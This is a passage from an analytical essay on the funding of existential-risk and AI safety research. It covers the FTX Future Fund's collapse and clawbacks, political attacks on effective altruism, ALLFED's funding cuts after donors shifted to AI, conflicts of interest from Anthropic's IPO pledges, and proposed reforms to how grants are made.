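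Shared funding rounds such as Lightcone Commons could make this worse, because a false rumour can reach every evaluator at once. They could also make it better, because one bad reference won't necessarily stop an applicant who can be funded without majority support.

Applicants could correct many of these errors if funders explained their rejections, but funders often don't. Before Good Ventures withdrew, Habryka had asked Open Philanthropy to support Lightspeed Grants, a project meant to let more donors fund important causes. He says that after six months of delay, Open Philanthropy unexpectedly told him it would fund only his work on LessWrong, without ever having asked how much money he needed. He had already sensed from chance conversations with its staff that they thought the project was a waste of time.

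Grantmakers have many applications to read, which leaves little time to explain rejections, and a detailed explanation invites an argument. Moskovitz said in 2024 that he would be "less legible" because people used any extra information to attack him. Saying less probably saves him some arguments, but it leaves a rejected applicant unable to tell whether the proposal was weak, the topic was off limits or someone had spoken against them. The "troublemaker" message that Cremer published could describe deliberate retaliation or one bad reference that several funders believed.

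## How did FTX's collapse and political hostility change the cost of taking the money?

When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, grantees learned that a donor's promise could suddenly become worthless, and that they might have to repay money they had already spent. Since 2025, opponents of AI regulation have also treated a link to effective altruism as a reason to dismiss research, whatever its quality. These financial and political risks give researchers prudent reasons to avoid EA money, but there is little sign that research organisations have given it up as a result.

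### A fund that spent quickly

The FTX Future Fund launched in February 2022 with money mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried. It planned to give at least $100 million, and possibly up to $1 billion, in its first year. By 1 September it had awarded $160 million (Fortune (2022)).

Only part of the $132 million that the fund had committed by mid-June was for existential risk. About $30 million was for biological risks and recovery from catastrophes, about $20 million for AI, and another $34 million for effective altruism itself.

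The fund tried to make decisions quickly. It gave more than 100 people, called regrantors, budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, and usually approved their recommendations within 72 hours. Its open call drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks and led to 69 grants. Nearly half of all the fund's grants were for less than $50,000. Many recipients were probably individuals who dealt with a regrantor and knew little about FTX's finances.

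### What people said before November 2022

The pseudonymous essay that did not win the movement's criticism contest appeared ten weeks before FTX's bankruptcy. Its author argued that a scandal around Bankman-Fried would inevitably damage effective altruism, so members had a reason to defend him and to discourage criticism of cryptocurrency. The author also criticised 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers organisation, for presenting Bankman-Fried as a role model without treating his donations as a conflict of interest, but did not predict fraud. One reader later replied that almost any funder creates a conflict of interest, and that having ten large donors from ten industries would only make the conflicts milder and more widespread.

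Some people also described earlier private doubts about Bankman-Fried's character in comments on the resignation letter by Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, who had run the fund. A former employee of his trading firm, Alameda Research, recalled telling at least a handful of people that Bankman-Fried belonged in a jail cell, but thought they took this as hyperbole. Another commenter had asked some of the movement's leaders about him in 2021 and heard only that Alameda's early staff had left on bad terms. These recollections date from after the collapse, when people had a reason to remember being suspicious.

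Lightcone, Habryka's organisation, accepted a Future Fund grant despite doubts about Bankman-Fried's honesty. A commenter who answered for Lightcone said that almost everyone they had asked thought he lied much more than most people, although nobody expected large-scale fraud. The commenter thought it acceptable to take money from people who seemed immoral, provided they gave it openly and willingly. It might even be better than taking money from a good donor, who would then have less to spend on something else. The commenter also expected FTX's money to leave Lightcone more freedom than other grants would. But when Lightcone needed a loan to buy property, the commenter preferred another funder, because borrowing from FTX would have tied the two organisations together for years.

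So someone who thinks badly of a donor can see nothing wrong with accepting a grant but still avoid a closer relationship out of prudence. Another commenter suggested that grantees announce their reservations when they accept a grant, so that acceptance wouldn't look like endorsement. They pointed out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had often criticised Open Philanthropy, its largest funder, and they did not think this had hurt its chances of further grants.

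### Unpaid grants and clawbacks

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers to cover Alameda's losses, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. The Future Fund's team resigned as the company failed, and wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed. The five who signed the letter included MacAskill and Nick Beckstead. Beckstead had earlier investigated grants for Open Philanthropy. Some of the same people had helped to run both funders, so the Future Fund was less of an alternative to Open Philanthropy than it had looked.

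Recipients still waiting for money had to find it elsewhere or stop work. The news organisation ProPublica, for example, told its staff that it would use other resources to continue a project, whatever happened to the rest of the grant (Fortune). Recipients who had already been paid faced a possible clawback, a legal demand from a bankrupt estate to return the money. US bankruptcy law lets an estate recover some gifts that a company made in the two years before it filed for bankruptcy, even from recipients who did nothing wrong. The Future Fund had existed for less than nine months, so all of its grants fell within that period.

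The same person could face both problems. Suppose the fund had promised $200,000 to a researcher, who had received half and spent it on an assistant's salary. The bankruptcy would cost the researcher the unpaid $100,000, and under a full clawback they would also have to repay the $100,000 they had already spent. Someone who had refused the grant would have done less research in 2022 but owed nothing.

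The best-documented repayment came from Effective Ventures, a pair of charities in the UK and the US that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. *Charity Inquiry* (2024), a report on the UK charity by its regulator, the Charity Commission, shows that even an innocent recipient had a lot of work to do. When FTX failed, the charity held £3.3 million and $300,000 of FTX's money. The trustees set these sums aside and obtained clearance from the National Crime Agency. Without this clearance, an organisation that handles property it suspects is criminal could commit a money-laundering offence. The trustees then took independent legal advice and agreed to return $4,246,503.16.

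Together the two charities paid the estate $26,786,503, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to Effective Ventures. By subtraction, the American charity's share was about $22.5 million. Effective Ventures said the money had come either from FTX originally or from donors who knew about the settlement and supported it, so new donations would not pay for it. A law firm it had hired found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud.

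The Charity Commission concluded that the trustees had acted diligently but criticised the charity's earlier governance. One trustee ran the FTX Foundation and another advised the Future Fund without pay, so it was not always clear whom they were acting for. Until October 2022, the charity did not require new trustees to disclose possible conflicts of interest. The Commission found no evidence that these conflicts had affected the handling of FTX's money.

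Effective Ventures repaid everything, but that doesn't show whether it acted from conscience or to avoid a lawsuit, and it could easily have had both reasons. Its leaders concluded that it had concentrated too much in one place. After the settlement, they announced that its projects would become separate legal entities, partly so that trouble at one would do less harm to the others.

FTX's estate was still settling with charities almost two years after the bankruptcy. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Reaches Settlements With Silicon Valley Charity, Evolve Bank* (2024) reports two deals that would bring in about $21 million. Evolve Bank would pay $12.77 million, which leaves roughly $8 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

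Much less is known about universities. The American Bankruptcy Institute carried a report that university-linked projects had received more than $13 million from the Future Fund, and that at least 20 researchers at top universities had each received over $100,000. The universities do not seem to have published a joint account of what they spent, froze or returned. Losing a grant was probably much harder for people who had left jobs to live on one than for salaried professors. Open Philanthropy later recommended $753,162 to help individual Future Fund grantees move to other careers or projects.

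FTX's collapse therefore made depending on any single donor look riskier. It is a weaker argument against EA money in particular, since a grant from any company later found to be fraudulent would have carried the same risk. Moskovitz's and Tallinn's grants were not part of the bankruptcy.

### How funding became part of the story about research

A grant can also damage a researcher's credibility. In early 2024, the research group AI Impacts released a survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of control, at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some AI researchers thought the survey favoured alarming answers. The same paragraph noted that Open Philanthropy and other funders that promote effective altruism had partly paid for AI Impacts'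 work.

The main scientific objections were about the survey's questions and respondents, not its funding. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had declined to take part because several questions asked people to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task. He also doubted that most respondents had analysed the risk carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, objected that the questions gave no mechanism for extinction. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face said the survey left out conferences on AI ethics. Only around one in seven of the roughly 20,000 people AI Impacts invited had responded, and those most interested in the subject may have been the most likely to do so.

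All of these criticisms would apply equally if a government research council had paid for the survey. The funding matters only as a possible explanation for why AI Impacts chose such questions, and *Scientific American* offered no evidence that a funder influenced the choice. Katja Grace, who led the survey, joked in reply that she could "probably denounce EA or something", but pointed to her own article on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction. She also said her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people thought. AI Impacts can change a question that critics object to, but it can't do much about readers who distrust it because of who paid for the survey.

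By then, reporters were already examining the movement's ties in Washington. According to VentureBeat, Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon had written of a "small army" of effective altruists in the capital and quoted an anonymous biosecurity researcher who called the funders' reach "an epic infiltration". VentureBeat added that Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had long-standing ties to the movement and had sat on a trust that helps oversee Anthropic. Many of these grants and jobs were public, though "infiltration" suggests secrecy. A more careful complaint is that officials heard from several experts who seemed independent but relied on the same few donors, which officials could reasonably want to know.

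Coverage still mentions funding even when critics of AI companies might welcome the work. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) wrote about Redwood Research, a nonprofit that had investigated misbehaving OpenAI agents, under a headline that mentioned the $36 million grant it ran on. Stan linked the next wave of such money to the stock market listings of AI companies. Unlike the remark about AI Impacts, this identifies a specific conflict of interest, because future donors could lose money if research damaged those companies.

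### Attacks by officials, industry and the press

By late 2025 the criticism had become a political campaign. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, argued that "propaganda money" from Open Philanthropy had turned Americans against AI (Fortune (2025)). He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had traced much of the funding for hundreds of pro-regulation groups to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried.

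Anyone studying the field's funding would draw up broadly the same list of donors as Weiss-Blatt, but Sacks's conclusion about public opinion doesn't follow from it. He cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many ways for this comparison to show what effect the donors had. In the same article, Open Philanthropy appears to have replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and benefits.

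People in the industry were also raising money to fight regulation. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, lists the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman among the contributors to Leading the Future, a political committee. The post quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that nonprofits tied to effective altruism had championed some of the state policies that the committee's side opposed. The committee's backers had money at stake too, so a reader who discounts research because of its funders should also discount the backers' claims.

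The conservative press examined particular grantees. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that the Horizon Institute, which places technology experts in government, had started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy. The Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* made a similar complaint about the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays the salaries of reporters at outlets such as Bloomberg and *The Guardian*.

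Senior officials joined the attacks on effective altruism in September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, traced the push for AI safety to a "pretty dystopian" ideology (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*).

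A memo then circulated in the White House that accused the movement of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and of putting "shrimp over families". A political adviser to Trump who did not work in the White House wrote it, according to Curi and Caputo (2026) in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. They also quoted a Democratic donor with money in an AI company who called the movement's beliefs crazy and dangerous. In October, Wang (2026) alleged in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the *Stanford Review*, that there was a premeditated campaign that ran through political committees, philanthropies and research nonprofits. Shared funding is consistent with coordination, but it would also occur if donors had chosen groups that already agreed with them.

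Criticism also came from the left. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argued that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. It also reported an uproar over the decision by Manifund, a fundraising body in the movement, to hire Caroline Ellison, the convicted former head of FTX's sister trading firm, Alameda.

The movement's defenders mostly defended it as a whole. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said its ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes", and pointed out that much more of its money goes to global health than to AI (eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026)). *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (Jamil, 2026), published in the philosopher Peter Singer's newsletter, made a similar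 argument and cited donations that were expected to save over 340,000 lives. These are good answers to the charge that effective altruists don't care about living people, but they do little to help someone with a grant to study human extinction, because that is the work the officials were attacking.

The attacks may not have persuaded the public. Forlini cited a poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and reported that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the administration's campaign began. But researchers who want to advise the government need particular officials to trust them, whatever the public thinks.

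### Has anyone dropped or hidden the money?

The nearest case is Humans First, a conservative campaign against AI companies. It grew out of a Center for AI Safety project, and its early funding came from Open Philanthropy. Kremer, an organiser of the campaign, told the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* that working together had been a great idea in theory but "just wasn't going to work", because the left and the right operate so differently. The *Examiner* suspected there were other reasons. The campaign may have left to protect its standing with Trump's supporters, but it is an advocacy group, and it isn't clear that it turned down any money.

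Anthropic's leaders have distanced themselves from the movement's name, and they lose no grants by doing so. By contrast, Justen, who works at Tarbell, opens *A guide to the AI tribes* by disclosing that Coefficient Giving funds the centre and is "a major player in this story". Others may have quietly refused funding, especially groups that work with Republicans.

If a group did refuse the money to protect its reputation, that would be little evidence of whether it thought the money was tainted or likely to bias its work. A group worried only about its reputation would take the grant if nobody could ever find out, while one that believed the money would compromise its research would still refuse. Reputational caution also depends on the audience. In September 2026, a group that briefed Republican officials had far more reason to avoid an EA grant than a historian of famine who had no dealings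 with Washington. Donors weigh their reputations too, as Good Ventures did when it stopped funding several subjects in 2024.

Refusing the money may not protect a group's reputation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has repeatedly said he isn't a member of the movement, but the White House memo named him among the people who built the movement's network. Switching from a Coefficient grant to one from the Future of Life Institute wouldn't help with the *Washington Examiner*, which listed the institute among Tarbell's funders with "strong connections" to effective altruism, even though the institute denies any affiliation.

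## What does avoidance do to the field's funding, and what other money is there?

Refusing a grant rarely shrinks the field's funding, because the donor can give the money to someone else. But it can change who stays in the field if the people who refuse can't find other support. The documented losses happened because the main funders have moved most of their catastrophic-risk money to AI since 2024. Other money exists, but much of it pays for different work or comes from AI companies and their staff.

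### How refusals could tilt the field

Suppose 100 people want to study existential risk, half with outlook A and half with outlook B. A donor who prefers outlook A funds 30 of the A researchers and 10 of the B researchers, and the other 60 people leave for other work. The field is now 75% A, although nobody has changed their mind. If half the funded B researchers then refuse their grants and leave too, the field becomes 86% A.

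| What happens | A researchers at work | B researchers at work | Share with outlook A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The donor funds 30 A and 10 B | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Five of the funded B researchers refuse and leave | 30 | 5 | 86% |
| They leave, and the donor funds five more A researchers | 35 | 5 | 88% |
| They refuse, but other money keeps them at work | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Nobody refuses, and a second funder picks 30 of the 60 people without grants at random | 40 | 30 | 57% |

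Most of the shift toward A comes from the donor's own choices, which raise A's share from 50% to 75%. The five refusals add another 11 percentage points. If only one B researcher refused, A's share would rise to just 77%.

A second funder could reduce the imbalance by much more than refusals increase it. If that funder picked 30 people at random from those without grants, about 10 would be A researchers and 20 would be B researchers, because the donor passed over more B researchers. The second funder would only have to choose independently of the donor, not prefer outlook B.

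The example exaggerates in one way, since people without grants can often keep working in university jobs. It also assumes that the donor never reacts. A donor who lost several good researchers might start to choose differently, which is probably the best result someone who refuses on principle could hope for. But donors don't hear from people who never apply, so they can't react to those refusals.

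Nobody can put real numbers in the table, because nobody knows the outlooks of those who applied for grants, those who received them and those who refused them. But the record shows which way the money moved and what happened to one group that lost funding.

### The money that moved to AI

In the July 2025 comment described earlier, Florian Jehn wrote that the review he wrote with colleagues felt "a bit like a requiem to the field", because so much of the funding had gone to AI. He accepted that many people think the danger from AI is imminent, but didn't think this justified leaving other research "dying on the vine". He asked readers to imagine that five years had passed, AI had caused no catastrophe, and most organisations working on the other risks had closed.

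This argument for insurance should appeal more to a funder who is unsure how soon AI will become dangerous than to one who is nearly certain that the next few years will decide everything.

The move is much more visible in grants than in publications. Jehn and colleagues found that AI made up about a quarter of the field's annual output, while about 85% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendations went to AI, according to the outside breakdown cited earlier. These shares aren't strictly comparable, because a lot of AI safety research is never published in journals. Publications also lag behind grants by a year or more, so a count that ends in 2023 would miss the effect of cuts made since then.

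The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supplied most of ALLFED's money for years. At the end of 2024, ALLFED learned that it would get far less than expected because the fund was turning towards AI safety. Its co-founder then launched an emergency appeal for $800,000 over 2025 (Denkenberger, in *ALLFED emergency appeal*). He wrote that ALLFED would have to halve its budget and make large cuts to its team in June without new money.

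Open Philanthropy did not fund ALLFED's appeal. When a donor asked why, ALLFED replied that several Open Philanthropy teams had discussed the appeal and had not seen a fit. ALLFED had never received a grant from Open Philanthropy and said nobody had given it a direct reason.

Denkenberger did not dispute that AI safety should get more money in total than food resilience. He argued that an extra dollar for resilience was still competitive, partly because AI could help cause a war, a pandemic or a collapse of infrastructure. ALLFED has published its own estimates supporting this, though it has an interest in the answer. But he was asking for relatively little, since ALLFED's annual needs came to less than 1% of what effective altruists were spending on AI safety.

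In November 2025 a further appeal, *Support ALLFED at a critical juncture*, reported that the cuts had gone ahead, halving ALLFED's programmes and team. ALLFED needed about $400,000 beyond what it expected from major funders to keep its core staff and most important projects going for a year. A few donors offered to match gifts up to a total of $20,000.

It isn't clear how much the first appeal raised. People who replied to it mentioned gifts of $100 to about $6,000, and even at $6,000 each, reaching $800,000 would take more than 130 gifts. Small donors can keep a project alive but can't easily replace an institutional funder.

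Small sums matter at this scale. ALLFED estimated that one full-time researcher with support costs around $80,000. At that rate, the $161,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025 for catastrophic risks other than AI and biology would pay for about two people. According to the November appeal, Founders Pledge and Longview Philanthropy were the only effective altruist funders of catastrophic risk work that still seemed active on nuclear weapons.

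ALLFED lost its money because its funders' priorities changed. It had not refused any funding and had publicly asked for more. Other researchers lost support for the same reason when Good Ventures withdrew from several subjects in 2024. There is no comparable total for refused funding, because no figure is available for the amount declined even in the best-documented cases, such as the Alignment Research Center's.

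Some losses would be hard to assign to either cause. A scholar of nuclear winter who dislikes longtermism might have decided in 2025 not to apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. They probably wouldn't have got a grant anyway, so they lost little by not applying. An AI safety researcher who refuses to apply gives up a much better chance of a grant, but the field loses less because a funder with a large AI budget can more easily find someone else to fund.

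Avoidance could still make the shift worse. If people who think the field pays too much attention to AI stop applying, grantmakers will see fewer good proposals on other risks and may conclude that there is little to fund.

ALLFED's troubles also gave at least one observer a reason to depend less on large donors. The observer, who publishes Sentinel, had asked someone at Open Philanthropy about ALLFED and got no answer. They wrote that the episode had made the need for independence more obvious to them, and that they would ask Sentinel's readers to take out paid subscriptions.

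### Public money and university posts

The clearest example of public money for the subject is the Käte Hamburger Centre for Apocalyptic and Post-Apocalyptic Studies in Heidelberg. The German government gave it €9 million for its first four years, starting in 2021, according to *FYI there is a German institute studying sociological aspects of existential risk*, a post on the effective altruism forum. That is €2.25 million a year, roughly three times what ALLFED asked for in 2025.

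The centre is independent of effective altruist donors and has hosted a talk on longtermism that annoyed some effective altruists. One of them complained that MacAskill would not have recognised the views the speaker attributed to him.

But the centre mostly studies how people imagine the end of the world. A commenter who knew its work from a Cambridge conference on catastrophic risk said that the first issue of its journal was largely critical analysis of apocalyptic stories in fiction and conspiracy theories. The commenter compared some of the work to literary criticism of a novel about scientists. This may be good scholarship, but a researcher who models crop failure after a nuclear war could not simply move to Heidelberg and continue the same research.

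Research councils fund a much wider range of work and have no stake in longtermism. They have supported people in this field, including a co-author of Jehn's review who held a European Research Council grant. But their panels usually consist of specialists in established disciplines, and existential risk studies has no journal of its own to mark it as a discipline. An applicant may struggle to persuade economists or climate scientists that a study of human extinction belongs to their subject. Many councils also fund only universities and recognised research institutes, so they are less useful to a small nonprofit.

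The growth in government money for AI safety helps AI researchers who want to avoid effective altruist donors, but not people who work on famine, volcanoes or nuclear war, who have lost the most.

A university salary gives a researcher more freedom than any grant. The political scientist Daniel Drezner teaches a course on the end of the world at the Fletcher School, a graduate school of international affairs. He has called longtermism and related ideas "absurd theories" without needing a donor's approval. Knutsson was in a similar position when he rejected the Effective Altruism Foundation's guidelines.

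A teaching post pays for one person's time, but not for a team, a growth chamber for testing crops under nuclear-winter conditions, or staff who advise governments. Universities also create few permanent posts in a subject this small. Public and university money is therefore much better suited to an established academic who writes alone than to a recent graduate or an organisation like ALLFED.

### General foundations

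Drezner argued in April 2024 that ordinary philanthropic foundations should pay for more of this research. Few organised groups press governments about dangers that may be decades away, so anyone willing to spend money on the subject can have outsized influence on public debate. If foundations stayed out, he expected scholars to "gravitate to those plutocrats" and avoid telling them unwelcome truths.

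His argument combines selection with self-censorship, and he explains convincingly why a few donors matter so much. He is less careful about who the donors are. His examples of plutocrats include Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Marc Andreessen, but neither is a main source of the field's money. Andreessen's firm is helping to fight AI regulation, so a scholar would struggle to please both him and the field's main donors.

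General foundations have funded existential risk research before, as Templeton did at CSER. A newer source is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that includes MacArthur, Ford and Omidyar Network. In October 2025 it announced it would spend $500 million over five years. That averages $100 million a year, or almost two-thirds of what Coefficient Giving spent on technical AI safety in 2025.

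The coalition isn't part of effective altruism, so its money would suit a researcher who objects to the movement's philosophy. It would be less suitable for someone who objects to technology fortunes, since Omidyar Network's money came from eBay. The coalition wants to influence how AI affects democracy, education, culture, work and security, so a historian of automation would probably have a better chance of a grant than someone estimating the odds of extinction.

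### What AI companies and their staff have promised

By far the largest new sums come from AI companies. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI and holds a 26% stake worth about $130 billion, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the company, its founders and its staff have all promised to give away stock.

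In *'Voluntary, revocable'*, Canelakes (2026) set out how much each might give. Anthropic put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. About half its staff take part in a donation scheme in which the company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for each pledged by newer staff. The seven founders have promised 80% of their holdings. The news site TechCrunch estimated the value of the fund, the staff pledges and the match, using a share price of about $95. Scaled down to the offer price of $83, its estimates come to the following.

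| Source of donations | Approximate value at $83 a share | How firm it is | When it could reach charities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic has contributed the shares | No timetable |
| Staff pledges | $20 billion | Staff have pledged the shares | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Company match on staff pledges | $46 billion | Depends on the staff pledges | No date announced |
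| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Voluntary and revocable | Mostly from late 2027 |

Very little of this has reached a charity, and none of the gifts announced so far seems to be for research on existential risk. Anthropic has pledged $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter, a toy programme and another local charity. It has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million to a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits. It gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, but Canelakes counts that gift as policy spending.

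The Public Benefit Fund may never be a large source of money for the field. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives the labour market as an example of what the fund could address, and mentions large gifts to traditional nonprofits or direct payments to particular groups. AI safety research will stay inside the company, which sees it as commercially valuable as well as publicly beneficial. An existential risk researcher outside the company doesn't obviously fit any of these plans.

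Anthropic's staff are a more likely source of money. Olson reports that the company's founders and some of its employees have close ties to effective altruism. Those ties make them more likely than most rich people to care about existential risk, and any money they give through the movement's funds counts as EA money. Their grantees could also face the same political attacks as Coefficient's because of those ties.

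The new donors could greatly expand research on risks outside AI, such as famine and nuclear war, by giving it even a tiny share of these pledges. One-thousandth of the staff pledges, without the company's match, would be $20 million, or 25 times what ALLFED asked for in 2025. Nobody has promised to give this money.

Charities may receive less than the headline figures suggest. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) quotes Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, who thinks that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Staff can put shares in a donor-advised fund, an account that holds money for charity, and US law doesn't require such accounts to pay out anything in a given year. *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* (Weinberg) points out that shareholders bear part of the cost of Anthropic's match. They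 may not want the company to repeat it.

Timing is also a problem. In December 2025, the blogger jefftk (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, considered giving away some of his savings on top of his usual half of his income. He expected Anthropic's staff to donate perhaps billions of dollars, which would make a donation before then worth more than one afterwards. At the time, people were discussing a valuation of $300 billion, and a prediction market put the most likely listing date around June 2027. Anthropic listed seven months before that date, at about five times that valuation, so the case for giving early was stronger than he knew.

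His reasoning applies especially to the groups that lost their funding when money moved to AI. ALLFED cut its team in 2025, and most Anthropic staff can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. By then some of the researchers who left will have settled into other careers.

### More donors, tied to one share price

Anthropic has about 5,300 employees. If even a few hundred of them gave to existential risk research, a researcher whom Coefficient and Tallinn had both turned down would have many more people to ask. Good Ventures stopped funding wild animal welfare in 2024. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who heads Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder, and he expected midsize donors to play an outsize role.

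The benefit depends on who chooses the grants. Busy employees may well hand their money to an adviser, and Pollard thinks Coefficient Giving is well placed to direct much of it. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July 2026 that it might grow a lot but that he did not expect it to be "overwhelmingly dominant". If most of the new donors used Coefficient anyway, the field would have many more funders but hardly any more people deciding what it studies.

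More money could reduce the tilt toward outlook A even if the same people chose the grants. In the invented example, a donor who could afford 80 grants instead of 40 would run out of A researchers after 50 and have to give the other 30 grants to B researchers. A's share would fall from 75% to about 63%. But money also attracts newcomers, who will notice which outlook the donors prefer. *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a forum post from late 2025, recalled complaints from the months before FTX's collapse that people were pretending to care about a cause to get a grant. If the newcomers all professed outlook A, the extra money would leave the tilt unchanged or increase it.

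The new donors also have much more in common financially than the old ones. Between the first Thursday of trading and the following Monday, the estimated value of Anthropic's fund, staff pledges and match fell from $156 billion to $144 billion because the share price dropped by about $7. Each dollar drop in the price lowers the total by roughly $1.6 billion. If a research institute had ten Anthropic employees as donors, one bad year for the company would hurt all ten at once, even though the institute might seem safer than one with a single large funder.

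This makes the conflict of interest described earlier stronger than with Moskovitz or Tallinn. Even if an Anthropic employee would gladly fund research that hurt the company, their grantees would know that a damaging finding could be costly.

A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* explained how this could distort the field without any donor asking for it. Charities might avoid calling for a pause in AI development for fear of irritating people who could soon give them money. Advisers might stop recommending campaigns for a pause, even to clients with no AI shares, because charitable money is partly interchangeable. If an Anthropic employee pays for a charity's ordinary research, the charity can spend another donor's gift on such a campaign, and the employee may feel they have indirectly paid for the campaign. The commenter also feared that critics would portray grantees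 as a lobbying arm for Anthropic's shareholders.

Another participant said they had felt this pressure themselves, and that even after FTX's collapse they had been reluctant to insult Bankman-Fried in case he returned to power. If people defer to a ruined donor because he might recover, they will probably also defer to several thousand employees who are about to become rich.

A sceptic in the same discussion thought the movement was worrying too early, because Anthropic's wealthy staff might never sell their shares, or might give directly to charities of their own choice, as Moskovitz and Tallinn had managed their own giving. The first doubt is much weaker since the November listing. The second is still reasonable, because nobody knows which causes most of the staff will choose. But direct giving wouldn't remove the conflict, since a charity can censor itself for a direct donor just as easily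 as for one who gives through a fund.

Giving shares away wouldn't always end the conflict either. Sataua (2026) explains in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that a founder can give up 98% of their shares and still help decide how the founders' controlling block votes. Such a founder would have much less money at stake but would still run the company that the research might criticise.

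Moskovitz and Tuna, who invested early in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally, a spokesperson told *The New York Times*. They have not disclosed which nonprofit, so a researcher who wants to avoid money that depends on Anthropic's share price can't tell whether a particular grant comes from that nonprofit.

Some critics already think effective altruism is too close to the AI industry. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026), published on the day the shares began trading, called on humanists to take the lead instead. Researchers who agree will have more reason to refuse the movement's money than they had in 2021. Those who work on AI can at least seek government funding, but for those who study other catastrophes, Anthropic's employees may be the only new donors interested in their work.

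## What would make the money acceptable to its critics?

What would make the money acceptable depends on the critic's objection. Longer grants and more independent evaluators could reassure a researcher who fears losing funding or thinks a few donors steer the field. No change in procedure would satisfy someone who thinks the donor made the fortune unethically. Since 2022, funders have paid for criticism and brought in more evaluators, but the main donors still make the final decisions.

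### Cremer's list

During the 2021 dispute, funders said on the movement's forum that they wanted to pay for criticism. Cremer responded by writing them a draft called *EA Structural Reforms*, which Kemp had commented on. She separated the ideas she was fairly sure about from those that needed more study. She left out her reasons and said she would write them down only if she got a clear signal that it was worth her time.

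The ideas she was sure about included legal, financial and social support for whistleblowers. Every institution would list its funders on its website, and grantmakers would report their conflicts of interest in detail. Each year, effective altruists would submit and vote on worries about the central organisations, and one of those organisations would promise beforehand to address whichever got the most votes.

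Cremer also wanted effective altruists to make funding decisions collectively within five years. They would start with small pots of money in a safe cause area and compare voting methods. One was quadratic voting, in which people can cast several votes for something they care about, but each extra vote uses more credits than the last, so that three votes use nine credits in total. A public debate would come before each vote, and subject experts would always take part. Meanwhile, a random sample of effective altruists would review the decisions of an existing funding committee.

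This would give individual donors less power, but it might not make the field much more diverse, because a random sample of effective altruists would mostly share the movement's outlook. Cremer allowed for voters from outside the movement in some decisions. A LessWrong reader objected to going further in that direction, writing that most people don't care whether charity is effective, so the most democratic form of effective altruism would be to stop doing it.

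Another proposal was for each institution to halve its reliance on EA funding within five years, so that it would have to convince outsiders that its work was good. An institute that gets 90% of its $1 million budget from effective altruists would have to raise $450,000 elsewhere to bring that share down to 45% without shrinking. If it found no new money, it could comply only by cutting its budget to about $182,000. The rule could be good for an AI safety group with other funders to approach, but ruinous for an organization like ALLFED.

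Cremer was less sure about a "counter foundation" that would investigate effective altruist and other philanthropic institutions. Independent people would run it, with a guaranteed minimum budget proportional to the movement's other grants. If the guarantee was binding, funders couldn't cut the budget after an unwelcome report. The LessWrong reader thought it suspiciously self-serving for a critic to ask for money for critics. That suspicion is reasonable, but it would apply to anyone who proposed paying for criticism.

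### The Statement on Pluralism

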